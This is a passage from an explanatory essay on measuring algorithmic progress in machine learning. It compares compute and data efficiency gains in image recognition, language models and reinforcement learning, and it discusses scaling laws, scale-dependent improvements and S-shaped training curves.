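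Image recognition has a similar trade-off. GoogLeNet, a 2014 network, reached AlexNet's accuracy with 11 times fewer passes over the training pictures but used 2.6 times as much arithmetic per pass, so it needed 4.3 times less arithmetic in total. EfficientNet (2019) needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half the arithmetic per pass.

However, fewer passes over the same 1.28 million pictures don't correspond to less experience, because the network still needs all the pictures. The closer equivalent of Dorner's measure is the number of different pictures needed. Erdil and Besiroglu include this in their model, which describes a network's effective compute and effective data, both on logarithmic scales, as

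effective compute = constant + 0.159 × years + 0.154 × ln(compute)

effective data = constant + 0.019 × years + 0.063 × ln(data).

A year of better methods therefore improves accuracy as much as multiplying compute by exp(0.159/0.154), or 2.8. The same year is equivalent to having only exp(0.019/0.063), or 1.35, times as many images, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain. By this estimate, progress in image recognition mostly reduced the compute needed, while progress in Atari agents since 2019 has mostly reduced the data needed.

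That contrast may not hold for supervised learning in general. Cunningham and colleagues cite the 2024 study of language models for the claim that most progress in that field has consisted of making better use of data.

### Gains that depend on scale

Most of these estimates give one rate of progress for all amounts of training compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that this is badly wrong for language models. They trained small models with and without the main improvements introduced since 2012 and measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well.

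Together, the tested improvements saved a factor of 7.9 at the smallest scale, less than the 21.7 given by multiplying their separate gains, because the improvements partly overlap. Including other researchers' estimates for better data and other untested changes brings the total to about 76. Earlier work had estimated progress over the same years at a factor of 22,000.

Most of the difference seems to come from two changes that save more compute as models get bigger. One is the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The other change is a better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more training text.

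A hypothetical example shows how such a gap grows. Suppose two methods perform equally well at 10^16 FLOP, but each further improvement of the same size takes 10 times as much compute with the new method and 20 times as much with the old one. The new method's advantage then doubles with every tenfold increase in its compute, reaching 64-fold at 10^22 FLOP even though neither method has changed.

Extrapolating to the compute of a large model in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total 3,360-fold reduction in the compute needed. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this reduction on a logarithmic scale. The estimate extends far beyond their experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million weights, so a small error in the LSTM's scaling would change the total a lot. They also acknowledge that the LSTMs might have performed better with more tuning.

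Gundlach and colleagues' result resembles Christiano's argument that some progress in chess consists of adapting software to bigger computers. They add that when gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the old method chosen for comparison. For example, mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each word, improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs as compute grows, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold, so the rate relative to those is zero.

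Dorner's results for robots that read joint positions hint at the same pattern. In all five tasks, the record improved faster for the higher of the two target scores.

| Task (lower and higher target score) | Doubling time, lower score | Doubling time, higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (1,000 and 3,000) | 24 months | 8 months |
| Ant (1,000 and 3,000) | 16.4 months | 11.6 months |
| Walker2D (1,000 and 3,000) | 14.6 months | 10.9 months |
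| HalfCheetah (2,000 and 6,000) | 8.8 months | 7.3 months |
| Humanoid (2,000 and 6,000) | 6.5 months | 4.8 months |

In Atari the pattern was mostly the reverse, with slower progress towards the stronger agents' scores. The control results could also arise because the record for a high score starts later, when an agent first reaches it. That agent may have been very inefficient, which would make later progress look faster.

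Progress has been uneven in both reinforcement learning and supervised learning, which a single doubling time does not show. Atari agents improved quickly in 2015 and hardly at all in 2016. Agents that predict a distribution of rewards led to a new series of gains in 2017, but Dorner found no new record on the full set of 57 games between 2018 and August 2020. In language models, the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimate.

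### Scaling laws for single agents

In supervised learning, a network's error usually falls smoothly as compute grows, so researchers can estimate how much compute an old method would need to match a new one. Jones found similar regularity in the Elo ratings of Hex programs. A single agent's game score is harder to use this way. In StarPilot, a shooting game from the Procgen set, an agent has to learn to aim and dodge before it can score 5 or 10 points, but then needs little more skill to reach 15 or 20.

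Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, measure performance in units of compute. They train networks of many sizes by the same method. An agent's "intrinsic performance" is the least compute any of these networks needs to reach the same score. If the best-sized network needs 10^15 FLOP to score 15, every agent that scores 15 has an intrinsic performance of 10^15 FLOP.

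On this scale the learning curves become regular. Intrinsic performance I depends on the number of weights N and the number of steps of experience E as

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E),

where the other symbols are constants fitted to each game. Kaplan and colleagues had found a formula of the same form for language models. If experience is plentiful, the second term vanishes and only a larger network helps. If the network is large enough, only more experience helps.

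The best network size therefore grows as a power of compute. For language models, the most careful estimate of the exponent is about 0.5, so a hundredfold increase in compute should go into a network ten times larger and ten times as much data. Hilton and colleagues found exponents between 0.40 and 0.65 in three Procgen games and about 0.76 in a one-on-one version of Dota 2. At 0.76, the same increase should go into a network 33 times larger and only three times as much experience. They regard their exponents as too uncertain to show a real difference from language models. A clearer difference is that the best networks for the games were smaller than language models trained with the same compute, sometimes by several orders of magnitude.

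Intrinsic performance can't predict what score a larger run will reach, because it is itself defined in terms of compute. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) used a form of Elo to make such predictions in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. Two agents play the same set of levels separately, and the one with the higher score on a level wins it. The ratings rose by 241 points for each tenfold increase in compute in StarPilot, and by 224 in Craftax, a survival game with randomly generated worlds. Laws fitted to small runs predicted the results of runs with up to 100 times as much compute.

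The best network size grew as compute to the power of 0.44 in one game and 0.43 in the other, close to the figure for language models. But in one range of budgets in Craftax, the best network got smaller as compute rose. Zheng and colleagues connect this to interference between skills, which arises because an agent learning one part of a game collects little experience of the others. Language models don't have this problem because their training text doesn't depend on what they have learned so far. The researchers argue that scaling laws won't exist for every environment.

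### Speed and ceiling

Some methods for reinforcement learning stop improving before others do. The original OpenAI Five, for example, levelled off below the skill that Rerun reached. Khatri and colleagues (2025), who studied reinforcement learning on language models, therefore describe training with an S-shaped curve that has separate terms for the ceiling and for how fast the model approaches it. In its simplest form, for a model that starts at zero, the curve is

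score = A / (1 + (M/C)^B),

where C is compute, A is the ceiling, M is the compute that reaches half the ceiling, and B sets the steepness. They found that some design choices raise the ceiling while others mostly change the speed.

In a hypothetical example, two methods both have B = 1. The old one has a ceiling of 60% and reaches half of it after 1,000 GPU-hours. The new one has a ceiling of 70% and reaches half of it after 4,000 GPU-hours.

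| Target score | GPU-hours, old method | GPU-hours, new method | Apparent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 10,000 | half as efficient |
| 59% | 59,000 | 21,000 | 2.8 times as efficient |
| 65% | never | 52,000 | no ratio exists |

A study with a target of 50% would reject the new method, and one with a target of 65% couldn't assign it a number. Supervised learning has limits too. Gundlach and colleagues subtract an error of 1.9 from every language model's results because no method could remove it. But they use the same limit for LSTMs and transformers, so an LSTM with enough compute could in principle reach any target that a transformer can. Doubling times make sense under that assumption, but they often don't in reinforcement learning.

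### A comparison that could settle the question

The best argument for similarity is that the two fields share many improvements. Hernandez and Brown credit the gains in image recognition partly to residual connections and normalisation. Residual networks also improved AlphaGo Zero by over 600 Elo points, and normalisation is central to CrossQ and SimBa. If better networks drive progress in both fields, similar rates would not be surprising.

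Progress in reinforcement learning may differ from progress in supervised learning because agents face problems that supervised learning doesn't have. An agent must find rewards before it can learn from them, so exploration methods like Agent57's can make it possible to learn a game that agents couldn't learn before, and no efficiency ratio can measure that gain. Agents also choose their own training data, and much of their recent progress has come from reusing that data more often, which takes more compute. On present evidence, the argument for a difference is stronger for the Atari and robot-control work since 2019, while the earlier Atari gains look more like those in image recognition.

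To settle this question, researchers would have to retrain old and new agents in one codebase, tune each the same amount, and record both experience and compute. DQN, Rainbow, BTR and BBF would be good candidates. Each agent would need several network sizes and several target scores, including some that the oldest agent can barely reach. Researchers would then use intrinsic performance to convert each score that DQN can reach into the compute that the best-sized DQN needs to reach it.

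If the compute needed for a fixed score halved every 9 to 16 months, reinforcement learning would be progressing like supervised learning. If the experience needed kept falling while compute stayed level or rose, Dorner's trend would reflect a trade of compute for experience. At BTR's speed, five runs on each of the 57 games take about 3,300 GPU-hours, so testing four agents at five network sizes would take roughly 66,000, plus tuning and extra time for the larger networks.
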